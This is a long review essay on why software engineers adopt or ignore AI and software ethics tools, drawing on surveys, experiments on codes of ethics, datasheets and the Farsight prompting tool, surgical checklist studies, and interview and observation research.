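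*How Do Software Companies Deal with Artificial Intelligence Ethics?* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2022) compares the practices of 39 companies that work with AI with the seven requirements in the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The companies did not address two of the requirements: societal and environmental well-being, and diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Vakkuri and colleagues describe these requirements as new to software development, and the foreignness account would attribute the neglect to that novelty. The incentives account explains the neglect equally well, because a company can seldom charge a customer for society's well-being.

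### Engineers who learn that public welfare is somebody else's subject

Engineers spend years learning what counts as engineering before they meet an ethics tool at work. The sociologist Erin Cech studied this process in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014). Cech followed students at four American colleges (326 students, according to Glessmer's 2025 summary) and tracked how important they thought professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness were. Their concern for public welfare declined significantly over the course of their degrees. According to a university summary of the study, it did not recover after college among those who took engineering jobs.

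This is stronger evidence than a single survey because Cech questioned the same people once a year for four years and again 18 months after graduation. It also complicates the idea that ethics fails because outsiders write it. EdTech Magazine's *How Technology Creates Culture Disengagement* (2013) reported that engineering students learn their own profession's code of ethics, which tells them to take the public's safety, health and welfare seriously. Their concern fell anyway. Cech blames the way engineering courses frame problems, which makes non-technical issues seem irrelevant. If that is right, the aims of ethics look foreign to many engineers before anybody shows them a toolkit, and rewording the toolkit would come after they have formed that view.

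The cause of the decline is less certain than the decline itself. Students who thought their programmes emphasised ethical and social issues were more committed to public welfare, but students who already cared may have noticed those parts of the programme more. The comparison between colleges gives some reason to suspect this, because the four differed in how strongly they emphasised such issues while their students' beliefs hardly differed. The two colleges with innovative teaching did no better than the traditional ones.

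### Which warnings machine-learning researchers liked

Surveys can also compare several texts on one subject, which comes closer to testing the effect of presentation. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers, randomly selected from those with papers at three major conferences, to read or watch introductions to AI safety, the field concerned with serious harm from advanced AI. The researchers rated each of eight texts and talks on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

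Participants preferred technical material written for machine-learning researchers, mostly by other machine-learning researchers. A series of posts by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt about how AI systems change as they grow ranked first, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last. In their comments, participants said they disliked philosophical approaches and speculation, and wanted to see empirical evidence and hear from AI researchers. The foreignness account would predict all of these results. Gates and Burns noted that people already worried about AI risk tend to admire the items that were least popular, so the advocates' own taste was a bad guide to what participants would like.

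The order does not depend only on who the author was. Gates, who isn't an AI researcher, came second with a talk about what AI researchers think, while Stuart Russell, who is a very prominent one, came fifth. A talk by an outsider may do well if its material comes from the audience. (The participants probably knew that Gates was running the survey, which may have made them kinder.)

Readers who commented on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* raised the more serious problem that participants may have liked Steinhardt's posts best because the posts contained so little to object to. They barely mention the problem of keeping AI systems under control and make no explicit claim about existential risk. The eight items also differed in content, author and style, so the ratings can't show which difference mattered. One commenter proposed swapping the authors' names on the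 same texts, which would have isolated the effect of authorship. Others pointed out that participants could like a text without changing their minds.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, asking for their views before and after each read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated Russell's text the most favourably, but none of the four shifted opinion by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a small effect, though it is less likely to have missed a large one.

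Field also found that 63% of the experts had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew nothing about it beyond the name. The term means that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the term were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. However, the correlation was only −0.23, so knowing the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry about the risks may also lead people to read the research. Although most of the experts knew little or nothing about the term, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

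### Who raises concerns, and what gets in the way

Neglect of ethics tools is no longer universal. In their review, Deng and colleagues report that many practitioners in early studies had never heard of fairness toolkits or similar aids until a researcher showed them one. Since about 2023, studies have more often described people who already use such tools and adapt them to their own workflow. Some of this change may come from whom researchers recruit. Companies have created specialist jobs in responsible AI, and a study that interviews those specialists will find plenty of tool use even if other engineers at the same company have never used a tool. Following up with the same people gives more convincing evidence. In one such study in the review, a researcher who had interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 returned to them in 2023, and the practitioners described a broad shift towards treating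 AI ethics as important.

Recent papers still report both explanations for non-adoption. Deng and colleagues found complaints about a lack of organisational support in nearly all of the 161 papers, and also found that tools still fit particular applications, fields and workflows badly. More than 120 papers reported that even practitioners responsible for this work often lacked expertise or training, and in several surveys that was the top difficulty. These counts show how widespread each complaint is, but they can't rank the causes, because a paper can report all three and the answers depend partly on what interviewers ask.

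The most detailed of the new surveys, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), covers software in general. Its respondents were 217 software practitioners recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 57% said their employer's software raised ethical issues to some extent. Of those who answered a further question, 38% said someone at work had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical.

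A survey by Olson and colleagues suggests that employers' incentives can interfere with attention to ethics. They asked which factor counted most when the respondent's employer developed new features. Of the 22 people who answered "meeting deadlines" and described the effect, 14 said that this priority interfered with attention to ethical issues. So did 14 of the 25 who answered "satisfying investor expectations". Both groups reported significantly more interference than people whose employers put quality first. The groups are small, though, and a respondent who is unhappy at work might complain about both deadlines and ethics. Web developers know accessibility guidelines well, as technical documents about things like colour contrast, but that familiarity doesn't seem to have helped much in the cases a few respondents described. Two wrote that their teams had put speed ahead of accessibility,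 and another noted that the guidelines are only a suggestion.

Among people who had noticed ethical issues, a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. About a fifth rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues. People who spoke up often also tended to say that their views changed the product (correlation 0.585). Olson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which employees whose concerns have no effect stop raising them. If so, a team's silence about ethics may come from being ignored, and an observer could easily mistake it for a belief that ethics is irrelevant.

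Women were more likely than men to take concerns to senior colleagues, and Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that their input had influenced the product. Sex, race and country overlapped heavily in the sample, which was 29% white men from richer countries and 28% Black women from the Global South, so neither difference can confidently be attributed to sex or race alone. Seventy-two respondents were South African, and Olson and colleagues think that the country's more communal working culture and its rules on corporate governance may explain part of the result. If so, willingness to speak up would depend at least as much on the workplace as on the person.

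### What self-report cannot show

Some studies contain evidence against their own survey answers. In the 2020 survey by Vakkuri and colleagues, 43% of companies said they could trace decisions back to individuals, but open-ended answers from many of these companies made the researchers doubt it. Most respondents felt their systems were predictable, yet 34% of the companies had run into trouble when a system behaved unexpectedly. Morley and colleagues found that their survey respondents felt fairly comfortable raising ethical concerns, but their interviewees said the opposite.

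The errors also run in different directions, so simply lowering the figures would not correct them. Morley and colleagues thought that some participants had not fully understood the questions and had given the answers they believed the researchers wanted, which would inflate the 91%. Olson and colleagues worried instead that confidentiality agreements and fear of losing their jobs would keep people from reporting problems.

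Survey answers about adoption are also predictions, and the three people who said they would adopt the 2025 tool had not yet tried it in a real project.

Practitioners find it hardest to report why they ignored a tool. If they have seen only a checklist written in philosophical terms, they cannot know whether they would have used one written in engineering terms. Those who blame a deadline know they were short of time, but they can only guess whether they would have used the checklist if they had had more.

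## Experiments on whether ethics tools change decisions

In experiments on ethics tools, researchers give a tool to some participants at random, withhold it from the rest and compare what the two groups decide. Such experiments are rare, and they mostly don't measure whether people adopt a tool, because the researchers give it to people who might never have opened it at work. They test whether the tool is effective, or some early step towards that.

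### A code of ethics and eleven decisions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code serves that purpose. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

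Participants imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. A randomly chosen group of 29 students and 49 professionals read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code of ethics, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The other 34 students and 56 professionals read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Both groups then read 11 scenarios and chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each. Many of the scenarios came from questions that programmers had posted online, on subjects such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. In one, participants chose between copying data onto a personal hard drive to keep working at home and staying late at the office.

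The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for either students or professionals. McNamara and colleagues logged the students' visits to the page with the code, and excluding the two who had barely looked at it didn't change the result.

How much this tells us depends on how large an effect the experiment could have detected. The power of a study is its chance of finding an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose that two groups of *n* people choose between two options and opinion is about evenly split. The smallest gap that the study has 80% power to detect is then roughly

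gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for the usual 5% significance threshold) and 0.84 (for 80% power). The professionals came to about 52 per group, which gives a gap of 27 percentage points. For the students it is about 35 points. If the code had changed the decisions of ten professionals in every hundred, which would be a good return on a page of text, the experiment had only about a one-in-six chance of noticing. That is before any correction for running 11 tests. McNamara and colleagues did correct for this, and if the code affected only one scenario, the correction would raise the 27 points to about 36.

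The published counts are compatible with fairly large effects in either direction. In one scenario, participants were asked whether they would write software to evade a test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics said they would (43%), compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it (38%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 13-point reduction to a 24-point increase. In a scenario about intellectual property, 71% of professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who had not. That gap would be significant on its own, but one such result in 11 tests is not surprising, and the students showed no similar gap (45% against 47%).

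So the experiment rules out a dramatic effect but little else. Because the comparison group had read a statement that ethics matters, the experiment also measured only what the text of the code adds to such a statement. Earlier experiments with simulated decisions, mostly outside computing, had given mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite several in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and two that found no significant effect. They adapted their design from one of those two, a 1998 study of business students.

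This result is hard to interpret as evidence about foreignness. The ACM is the developers' own professional body, so its code should seem less foreign to them than a philosopher's framework, but only 51 of the 105 professionals had heard of the ACM before the study. McNamara and colleagues did not report whether the code worked differently for people who had heard of it.

### The students who remembered Volkswagen

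After the scenarios, McNamara and colleagues let participants mention any news stories they had recognised. Nineteen students named the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official inspections and cut pollution only during them. None of the 19 would have written the test-evading software. Judging from the published counts, 12 of the other 44 students would have (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if someone helped them connect their own choices with notorious cases.

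This doesn't establish that knowing about the Volkswagen scandal changed students' decisions, because students weren't randomly assigned to learn about it. Those who follow engineering scandals may have cared more about ethics to begin with. Students were also asked about the software first, so those who had just agreed to write it had a good reason not to mention Volkswagen a few minutes later. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, which had by then cost the company about $30 billion. It is hard to believe that only one had heard of it, so mentioning the case is a poor measure of knowing about it.

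Even a real effect would not favour either account. A student might find the Volkswagen story more relatable than a list of principles because it is familiar, concrete and about engineers. But the story is also about getting caught, so the effect might come from fear of getting caught instead.

### A datasheet beside the data

Engineers might respond better to a tool that looks like something they already use. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed a standard datasheet for machine learning datasets that describes who collected the data and how, what the data contain, and which uses would suit them. The form comes from electronics, where every component has a datasheet, as *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) explains. Most of the questions in a dataset's datasheet are technical, but some are about consent and likely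 harm.

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately troubling task. A chain of jewellery shops wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders, and eventually predict suspicious behaviour. The engineers received 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had selected so that about 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Each engineer worked for about 25 minutes on their own computer, thinking aloud, without knowing that the study was about ethics. Boyd then interviewed them, first asking general questions about their plan and finally asking directly about ethical or legal issues.

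Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.22).

By the end of the interviews, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had named at least one ethical issue, five of them only after being asked directly. They knew about biased training data and privacy, but most had not mentioned them while working. Boyd suggests they may not have thought the data's origins were relevant to the task. This is close to what the foreignness account would predict, and incentives don't easily explain it, because nobody's revenue or deadline was at stake.

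One engineer with a datasheet changed position while reading it. The engineer had been dismissing its questions as not their concern, then reached one about whether anybody had analysed the impact on the people in the photographs, which nobody had. The engineer reported feeling uncomfortable and having thoughts "beyond the immediate task at hand". Engineers noticed an issue while reading the datasheet in six cases, and in three of them a technical passage was enough to prompt this, such as one on how the curators had selected the images.

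The study has several limitations besides its sample size. The datasheet stated that its source was heavily white and male and that the people pictured had not necessarily consented, so engineers who had it could raise these issues just by repeating what they read. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were in the news every day. Boyd also knew who had a datasheet when deciding which remarks counted as noticing an issue.

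Noticing an issue also doesn't mean an engineer will decide differently. The four engineers who considered replacing the dataset all had a datasheet, but the one who considered stopping the project altogether had none. Boyd's participants also received completed datasheets, whereas in a real company somebody has to write them.

### Warnings inside the prompting tool

Unlike a datasheet, which an engineer has to open, Farsight appears beside the work. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built it for people who make applications by writing prompts, the instructions given to a large language model. Before building it, they asked ten Google employees how they worked. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing prompts, and one software engineer admitted to avoiding compliance tools such as checklists "unless I have to".

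Each time the user runs a prompt, Farsight compares it with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures, and a small symbol changes colour if enough of them are similar. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with the relevant headlines and a few possible uses and harms generated by a language model. For a prompt that gives feedback on essays, one use is teachers marking students' work, and the harm is that students feel they are not getting personal attention. The lite version has only the symbol and the sidebar, while the full version adds a diagram where the user can edit the uses and harms and add new ones.

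Wang and colleagues then recruited another 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each participant first listed possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then applied one of three randomly assigned tools to a program that detects toxic text. The tools were Farsight, its lite version, and a Google Doc guide that combined Microsoft's method for anticipating harms with a published list of harm types. Finally, participants listed possible harms from an article summariser, again without help.

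| Tool used in between (14 people each) | Average change in harms listed unaided |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 (p = .0028) |
| Farsight, lite version | +3.00 (p = .0003) |
| Guide in a Google Doc | −0.14 |

These are large effects for a single session. Practice can't easily explain them, because the people with the guide had as much practice and did not improve. But as far as anyone could tell, the extra harms were no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. Seven raters, four of whom also wrote the paper, scored the harms without knowing which tool had led to them. Their scores hardly agreed (0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In practice, the experiment measured how many harms people could list a few minutes after using the tool.

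The Farsight study recorded participants' remarks but did not measure what they built afterwards. One participant wondered whether the application was still worth developing, and others thought of adding human review or an appeals process. Some found Farsight discouraging because it listed harms without offering ways to prevent them. One warned that people have an "empathy quota" and that the tool might use it up.

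The result doesn't show that familiarity made the difference. Farsight was also interactive, tailored its output to the user's own prompt and gave ready-made examples, and any of these could have produced the longer lists. The guide also helped once people had been asked to use it. They began to think more about who might use a product and who else it might affect, and several described its list of harm types as a "mental checklist".

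### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Surgery offers much better measurements of a checklist's effect, because hospitals count deaths. In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and introduce themselves by name and role. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

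Thousands of hospitals took up the checklist. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied 101 of these hospitals, covering more than 100,000 operations in the three months before they adopted the checklist and more than 100,000 in the three months after. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. A study of this size could probably have detected a fall in deaths of about a tenth of a percentage point, so low power does not explain the result.

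One explanation for the contrast is local ownership. Each of the eight hospitals had a local investigator leading the project, support from management and a checklist adjusted to its own routine. The investigators also learned where their hospitals were falling short before they introduced the checklist. Ontario's hospitals were responding to a government plan and did not have to train their teams formally. They reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, summarises an editorial in which the patient-safety expert Lucian Leape doubted such figures. If Leape was right, some teams were ticking the boxes on the checklist without having the discussions it calls for. Urbach and colleagues also note that, apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with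 extensive team training or used a much longer checklist.

Urbach and colleagues found no sign that hospitals' ownership of the checklist mattered. Hospitals that adopted it early, presumably with more enthusiasm, did no better than those that adopted it late. The type of checklist made no substantial difference either. Neither test is strong, because the date of adoption is a crude measure of enthusiasm and only nine hospitals were known to have written their own version. But 97 of the 101 hospitals had run some kind of special programme or training to introduce the checklist, so nearly all of them did more than pass on a form from the ministry.

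Study design explains at least part of the difference. In the four high-income hospitals of the 2009 study, one of which was in Toronto, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not a significant change (p = .18). The percentages imply about 18 deaths before the checklist and 11 after, a difference compatible with both a large benefit and Ontario's result. The significant fall came from the four poorer hospitals, which had more to gain. For instance, several of the eight hospitals had often failed to give antibiotics at the right time, and the checklist helped raise the proportion of patients who got them properly from 56% to 83%.

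Staff in the 2009 study also knew that researchers were measuring their results, which can improve performance by itself. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference, but the unobserved teams also knew about the study. At one high-income hospital, staff completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork, the knowledge of being studied, or luck could explain that drop. Both studies compared one period with another, and neither included a comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before.

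The case for local ownership is therefore plausible but unproven. Local ownership is also different from relatability. The checklist given to surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists in Ontario used clinical language, served aims they already shared and had a fixed place in the operation. It was familiar by most of the standards of the foreignness account, but making it compulsory still brought no measurable benefit.

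### The comparison nobody made

None of these experiments varied only how foreign the tool seemed. McNamara and colleagues compared showing people a code of ethics with showing them a sentence about ethical standards. Boyd compared having a datasheet with having none, and the hospital studies did the same with a checklist. Wang and colleagues changed the tool's location, content and format together.

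By the formula above, a trial that changed only the wording of the ACM code would need about 392 people per group, or 784 in total, to detect a gap of 10 percentage points in a single decision. McNamara and colleagues paid a survey company $4,000 for their 105 professionals. At that price, 784 would cost about $30,000.

Few researchers test whether ethics tools change decisions, even though such experiments can be inexpensive and many toolkits depend on the answer. In *Advancing Evidence-Based Social Sustainability in Software Engineering*, Ayoola, Andrade and colleagues (2026) complain that most people in their field invent interventions and then "shy away from *intervention studies*". They call for randomised experiments and long-term work inside companies, but say that recruiting even a reasonable convenience sample of professionals is nearly impossible because funders will not pay enough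 to attract them. They advise against recruiting online, a cheap way to reach hundreds of developers, because some participants pretend to have skills they lack or let an AI system do the task. They prefer to use students, or to run the experiment as an activity at a social event for developers, where somebody can watch the participants.

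## What interviews and observation show about how engineers place ethics

Unlike experimenters, researchers who visit laboratories and workshops or interview engineers at length can learn what engineers consider their own work before anyone gives them a tool. Several of these researchers met engineers who thought ethics was important but somebody else's job. Others met engineers who had ethical concerns but couldn't get anyone to act on them.

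### A laboratory where the subject never came up

In *Ethics as a rare bird*, Lee, Gans and colleagues (2019) set out to watch engineers make ethical decisions in a university laboratory of about 70 people, most of whom worked on materials and mechanical engineering. The laboratory seemed a good place to look because its members talked all the time. One morning, when the professor went to get coffee and asked a student how work was going, a small crowd soon gathered around the student's screen to argue about the results.

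One researcher visited every day for a week, then about once a week, and recorded 19 activities, from chance conversations to seminars. Nobody discussed ethics in any of them. One team was developing an electrical device to connect to the nervous system. Its members knew they would have to test it on people, but they talked instead about how to explain it to doctors. When another group presented an idea for gene editing, the audience asked many questions, mostly about the technology and its applications.

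Since waiting had not worked, Lee and colleagues interviewed 15 members using four questions from STIR, the method in which a visitor talks to researchers about their decisions. They asked each member what they were doing, why, how else they could do it, and who might be affected. By their count, only one person raised ethics without further prompting, and he was a business associate helping to set up a company, not an engineer.

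The researchers then invited six influential members to an hour-long discussion in the style of the Toolbox Project. All six joined in willingly and argued about ethics as intensely as they usually argued about technical problems. They agreed that engineers can't be responsible for a project's consequences, because managers tell them only what they need to know for their own part and make the final decision.

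Lee and colleagues conclude that the engineers failed to recognise occasions for discussing ethics in their daily work, but were not indifferent or reluctant. This fits the foreignness account well, because an invitation was enough to start the conversation even though the engineers' deadlines and authority had not changed. The engineers' own explanation, that they know too little and have too little say in decisions, fits the rival account instead.

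### Passing responsibility along

*Toward a pragmatic and social engineering ethics* (Sorenson, 2019) reports similar attitudes in industry. Sorenson spent five months observing and interviewing people who were developing an industrial robot in Denmark. One robotics engineer mimed ticking a "not relevant" box to show how he dealt with ethics. He thought a machine was ethical if it met the safety regulations and carried the CE mark. Others thought ethics belonged at the start of a project, in the decision whether to build a robot at all, which somebody else had already made.

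Sorenson saw the engineers make decisions throughout the project. They repeatedly discussed and changed even the lights that showed operators what the robot was doing. But these discussions were always about how the machine functioned, never about its effects on the operators or their working day.

Sorenson then told the engineers true stories about how robots had affected people's work, and they began to remember their own. One had helped automate how numbers were entered into a machine that bent sheet metal. Three years later the workers were still typing the numbers themselves, because they took pride in that part of the job and found feeding in the metal dull. Another recalled shipyard workers who had sabotaged a welding robot because it was taking over their better-paid welds. Both engineers acknowledged that thinking about the workers beforehand might have prevented the trouble.

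Even so, the engineers denied that any of this was their responsibility. The software developers said it belonged to the firms that install the robots, the installers said it belonged to the client, and the client said it belonged to the government. "The man with the money decides," one engineer said. Concrete stories from their own field had made ethics recognisable to them within a single interview, which is good evidence that presentation matters. But they thought responsibility came with the power to decide, and the stories did not increase their power.

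Software developers have another reason to think that consequences are someone else's responsibility. Since the 1970s they have divided large programs into modules that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, argue that this habit also divides up responsibility. They interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Almost all acknowledged that AI could do harm, and almost all considered preventing it another team's job.

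The people furthest from any finished product found it easiest to place ethical responsibility with others. One compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making machinery whose customer had used the pipe for gun barrels. A developer of translation demonstrations expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. Yet a technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality software directly to defence clients also felt some distance. He was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users, and wanted to be left out of customer conversations.

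Developers who build general-purpose components may not be able to answer a checklist that asks how people will use their system. One participant struggled with a privacy questionnaire because it asked how the company secured its data storage, which the IT department handled, so clearer wording would not have helped him. Another said he did not think about responsible AI because nobody above him had given him time to do so.

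The same developers could see harm when they stepped outside their role as engineers. One worked on a general-purpose AI framework, the kind of project whose developers are most likely to call their technology neutral. When friends asked whether he was helping drones kill people, he found it hard to say no.

### Ethics under other names

Engineers who say that ethics is not their job may be practicing some of it anyway. The engineers in Sorenson's study told a visitor that ethics didn't apply to industrial robots, but they took physical safety very seriously. "If there is something safety-related, we have to change it," one said. They were therefore following the part of their profession's code that covers public safety.

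Software engineers may treat quality in the same way. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21 of them about ethical concerns they had had at work. One interviewee called software quality "the core of ethics", because a company that sells an unreliable product is probably misrepresenting it. Two others wanted changes that a team could discuss without using the word "ethics". One worried that an insurance program would wrongly deny people flood cover because it rounded off the coordinates of their homes, and he proposed that it answer "maybe" for properties close to a boundary so that somebody could check. The other wanted a workplace app to stop tracking employees when they left the site.

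Ordinary work can also lead a team to talk about values directly. In 2013 the information scholar Katie Shilton coined the term "values levers" for practices that get design teams to reflect on and discuss values. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) gives examples from later research, including exercises in which product teams imagine attacks to look for security weaknesses.

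User testing did the same for one team that Widder and Nafus describe. The team was building an app that scanned customers' bodies and tracked their shape over time. Its members tried the scanner on themselves and told one another how they felt about the results. They realised that the scans could worsen some people's worries about their bodies, and designed a tutorial that warned users they might be shocked. The participant who described this credited much of it to the team's friendly relations, and none to company policy. Colleagues who get on less well might not have wanted to discuss scans of their own bodies.

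Lee's laboratory suggests a limit to this approach. Its members talked openly and spontaneously, which should have made it easy to bring up values, but as far as the observer could tell, they never did.

### What the observers counted

How rarely ethics seems to come up in interviews depends partly on what counts as ethics. Lee and colleagues wrote that only the business associate had brought up ethics without prompting, but their table of interview answers includes another case. Asked how else the work could be done, one interviewee replied that there were not many other ways, because of the "ethical limitation in implanting device in the body". A different interviewee named patients among the people the work might affect. A researcher who counted either remark as an ethical consideration would have found such considerations slightly more common.

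The observation was also fairly short. If one activity in seven had included some discussion of ethics, the chance of seeing none in 19 would be (6/7)^19, or about 5%. Lee and colleagues can therefore be fairly confident that such discussions were uncommon, but not that they hardly ever happened. The calculation also assumes that the 19 activities were a random sample, but for safety reasons the observer had only limited access to the chemistry and clean laboratories, where people may have had more reason to talk about hazards.

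However, a researcher can also count too much as ethics. If every bug fix qualifies, then all competent programmers practice ethics and the question loses its point. Sorenson had good reason to want more than safety from the robot engineers, who thought hard about whether a machine might injure its operator but overlooked whether it would take away the part of the job the operator enjoyed. Widder and Nafus interviewed a military AI researcher who worried about mathematically measurable bias in weapons, but less about bias in his customers' choice of targets. In both cases the engineers attended to harms they could find and fix within their own part of the system. They did more ethical thinking than they said, but it covered only some of the people their work affected.

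This matters to anyone who wants to write an ethics tool in engineers' own language. That language describes machine failures well but has fewer words for a machine that works exactly as the customer wanted and makes somebody's life worse.

### Problems that engineers saw and could not fix

Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked participants whether they had ever had ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on, and what had happened next, without giving them a list of principles. Those who described concerns had no trouble connecting ethics to their work. Seventeen described concerns about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance.

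What engineers could do about an ethical concern depended on how much of the business it called into question. Widder and colleagues distinguish between concerns about a bug, an intended feature, a whole product and the company's reason for existing. Employers often want bugs fixed, and a technical change may be enough. But an interviewee at a payday loan company saw no point in raising his objection, because it amounted to asking the founders to close the business.

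The most useful comparison comes from the engineer who worried about flood insurance, because he had also reported a problem with simulations of construction cranes. Everybody was on edge after several widely reported crane accidents, so his report led to a big investigation, which traced the problem to a data-entry error. When he proposed the "maybe" answer for flood insurance, the client said she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

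The same engineer raised both problems and described both in technical terms, so if foreignness were the main obstacle, the two reports should have fared about equally well. But the people in charge wanted only one of the problems solved. This comparison relies on one man's memory of two very different projects, so it isn't conclusive, but few other cases in these studies hold the engineer and the vocabulary constant.

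Software engineers are well paid and usually in demand, but many participants still felt unable to press their concerns. Some had families to support. One pointed out that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to leave the country if they lose a job and can't quickly find another. After a contractor in the aid sector raised a concern, a director told him that his career there was "pretty much over". A few people also found it harder to object to a boss who was friendly.

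Individual resistance sometimes worked. An engineer told his manager that he would rather be fired than release a rushed update to hospital software, and management reconsidered. The man who had wanted to limit location tracking resigned after his manager rejected the change as too much work, and he later heard that the client had cancelled the project. But when another developer turned down a contract on ethical grounds, the company hired someone else, and he came to think he should have taken the job and done it badly.

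Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, partly through online channels about software ethics. They say their results can't show how common any concern is. The study was bound to miss engineers who never notice an ethical problem, and an observer in a laboratory may miss concerns that people keep to themselves. The two kinds of study may therefore describe different engineers, or the same engineers at different times. Olson and colleagues suggested that people stop raising concerns that have no effect. A newcomer to such a team would hear few concerns, as in Lee's laboratory.

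Engineers who have already spotted the problem have little use for another checklist for spotting problems, but it might help them persuade others. Widder and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that fairness checklists can strengthen individual advocates' position, because a concern on an official form looks less like a personal complaint.

### The terms on which companies accept ethics

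In 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people employed specifically to work on AI ethics at eight technology companies. These specialists had already tried many of the remedies that follow from the foreignness account. They simplified their measurements, adapted them to each product and built them into systems that engineers used every day. At one company, they added a fairness measure to the platform for A/B testing, which compares two versions of a product on real users. Engineers could then see fairness next to the business figures without opening a separate tool.

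One participant said, "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." Measuring a problem rarely interferes with a product team's goals, but fixing it can delay a release or remove a feature. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, a scientist brought in before a major launch had three months and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The fairness measure was about as familiar in form and as well placed in the workflow as an ethics tool can be, so this is fairly strong evidence that familiarity alone does not make a tool effective.

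Management authority seems to have helped. At some companies, the specialists started with optional reviews and had to ask teams to take part. They later got senior managers to make the reviews compulsory. One participant said the ethics review was now just another step before release, like the privacy and security reviews. Product teams expected it, so they had to think about possible harms in advance. However, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed the ethics specialists, not the product teams, and many of the specialists admitted they had little insight into how those teams reached their final decisions.

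The specialists had no authority, so they did best when they presented ethics as a way to prepare for regulation or improve the product. This left out some problems, because a harm to people who will never be customers is harder to describe as poor quality than a fault that affects many customers. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the most basic version that a company can release. Co-optation can happen this way without anyone intending it, as specialists learn which arguments succeed and gradually stop making the others.

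These specialists also have to consider their own job security. In another interview study from 2023, Ali and colleagues described them as "ethics entrepreneurs" who try to change their companies from within and take on personal risk when they raise problems. Ahlawat and colleagues found that leadership support could disappear quickly, and several of their participants lost their jobs in layoffs before or after the interviews.

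Using numbers is one way to get ethics work accepted. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on 75 interviews with people who build, study or campaign about technology. Many of them regarded ethics paperwork as a chore that kept them from the real work of building systems. One machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, completed the release paperwork once, and after that it was always her job.

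The paperwork often included a model card, a short standard document that describes an AI model and its intended uses. Another engineer disliked model cards because two people might fill them in differently, so his team was trying to automate them. Widder argues that engineers take ethics more seriously when it looks objective and quantitative, and that this leads them to discount concerns based on personal experience.

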